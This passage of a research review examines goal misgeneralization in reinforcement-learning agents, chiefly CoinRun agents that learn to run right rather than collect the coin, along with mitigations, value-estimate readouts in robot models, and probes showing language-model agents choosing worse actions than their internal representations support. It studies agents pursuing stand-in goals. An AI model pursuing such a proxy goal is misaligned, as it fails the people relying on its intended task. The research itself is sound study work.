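The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never been trained to reach. They also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even when the new goal lacked the features they had originally learned to pursue. But Brown and Young inferred the scores from behavior. Comparing these scores with the critic's estimates for the same objects would show how often the two disagree across many agents, in more ordinary scenes than a level with a permeable wall.

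### Replications and more varied training

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the policy's failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that the agents had been hitting it by accident rather than steering toward it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained CoinRun agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right. The agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, it jumped repeatedly against the right wall while the coin lay behind the agent.

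Armstrong and colleagues then used a proprietary algorithm to construct two possible reward functions from the training data and images of the new levels. One rewarded reaching the right side and the other rewarded reaching the coin, and both fit the original rewards. A person chose the coin reward, and after training on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the coin may be missing from the agent's late features. They trained a second network to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. With the screen as input, this network triggered a request for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the features from the agent's penultimate layer as input, it triggered a request 6.1% of the time with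 the coin present and 13.4% without it, and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

If the late features don't represent the coin, a value probe on them can't respond to it either. But the second network was trained to get help at useful moments, not to detect coins, so it may not have used coin information that was in the features. A probe trained to detect the coin would be a more direct test. The 2020 study found coin detectors in an earlier layer of its agent, so a network may also detect coins in its early layers and discard the information in later ones.

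Small changes to where the coin appears during training can reduce this failure. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. At 2%, agents ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level about a third as often as agents trained with the coin always at the end, although more of them died or got stuck. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in new levels.

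The size of the effect at 2% is not obvious from the rewards alone. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze training in which a fraction α of levels distinguishes the true goal from a stand-in. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the stand-in but is otherwise perfect loses at most α on average. When α is 0.02, its average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, so imperfect training could produce it.

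This shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely. A few levels might have a large effect partly because the critic already predicts returns well in ordinary levels, so the advantages there are small. If the agent ran past a coin that the critic had predicted it would collect, the correction would be much larger.

These results describe the policy's behavior. Koch and colleagues didn't report whether the critic also began to respond to the coin in agents trained with varied coin positions, and no one appears to have replicated the permeable-wall experiment. Training on many games could separate success from cues such as a wall on the right, but an agent that recognizes each game could still learn a different stand-in for success in each one.

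### Agents that consult their value estimates

Some agents use value estimates when they act, and *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) classes them as value-based. Nauman and colleagues' 26-game Atari agent is one example. In such an agent, a shared representation of value could influence behavior in every game.

Other systems combine a separate policy with a value estimate at run time. *RynnValue* (2026) has a robot policy propose four movement sequences, scores a video associated with each, and selects the sequence predicted to reduce the remaining task time most. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the gradient of an action-value function to shift the policy's choices toward higher predicted returns.

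A good estimate of expected success may not help an agent choose between actions. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot model that proposes movements, predicts the resulting scene and estimates its value. The value estimate distinguished states that led to success from those that led to failure with an ROC-AUC of 0.90, but it was almost no help in choosing among movements from the same state. Suppose that success probabilities range from 10% to 90% across states, while the movements available in one state differ by only 2 percentage points. An estimate with typical errors of 5 points would rank most states correctly but often rank the wrong movement highest.

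Gao and colleagues did better with two new readouts trained on the outcomes of alternative movements. One predicted when the policy was likely to fail, and the other chose a replacement movement. Together they raised the success rate from 76.9% to 81.6% on familiar tasks, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks left out of the readouts' training. This is evidence that useful predictions of success can transfer between robot tasks. It doesn't show that the original policy used such a signal, because the readouts were added to the model.

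The gap that Luo and colleagues found in language-model agents on a grid also appeared in a simulated online shop. In 40% to 44% of cases, a probe identified the better of two products to click while the agent preferred the worse one. The agent preferred the better product while the probe picked the worse one in only 8% to 13%. When the researchers used the probe's readings to decide how to alter one model's activations, its average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, which suggests that the model could have chosen better with information it already had.

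Using the critic's estimates to choose moves would not have solved the original problem in CoinRun. An agent that did this and could predict the result of each move would probably have stopped at the permeable wall, but it would still have ignored the coin on the way.
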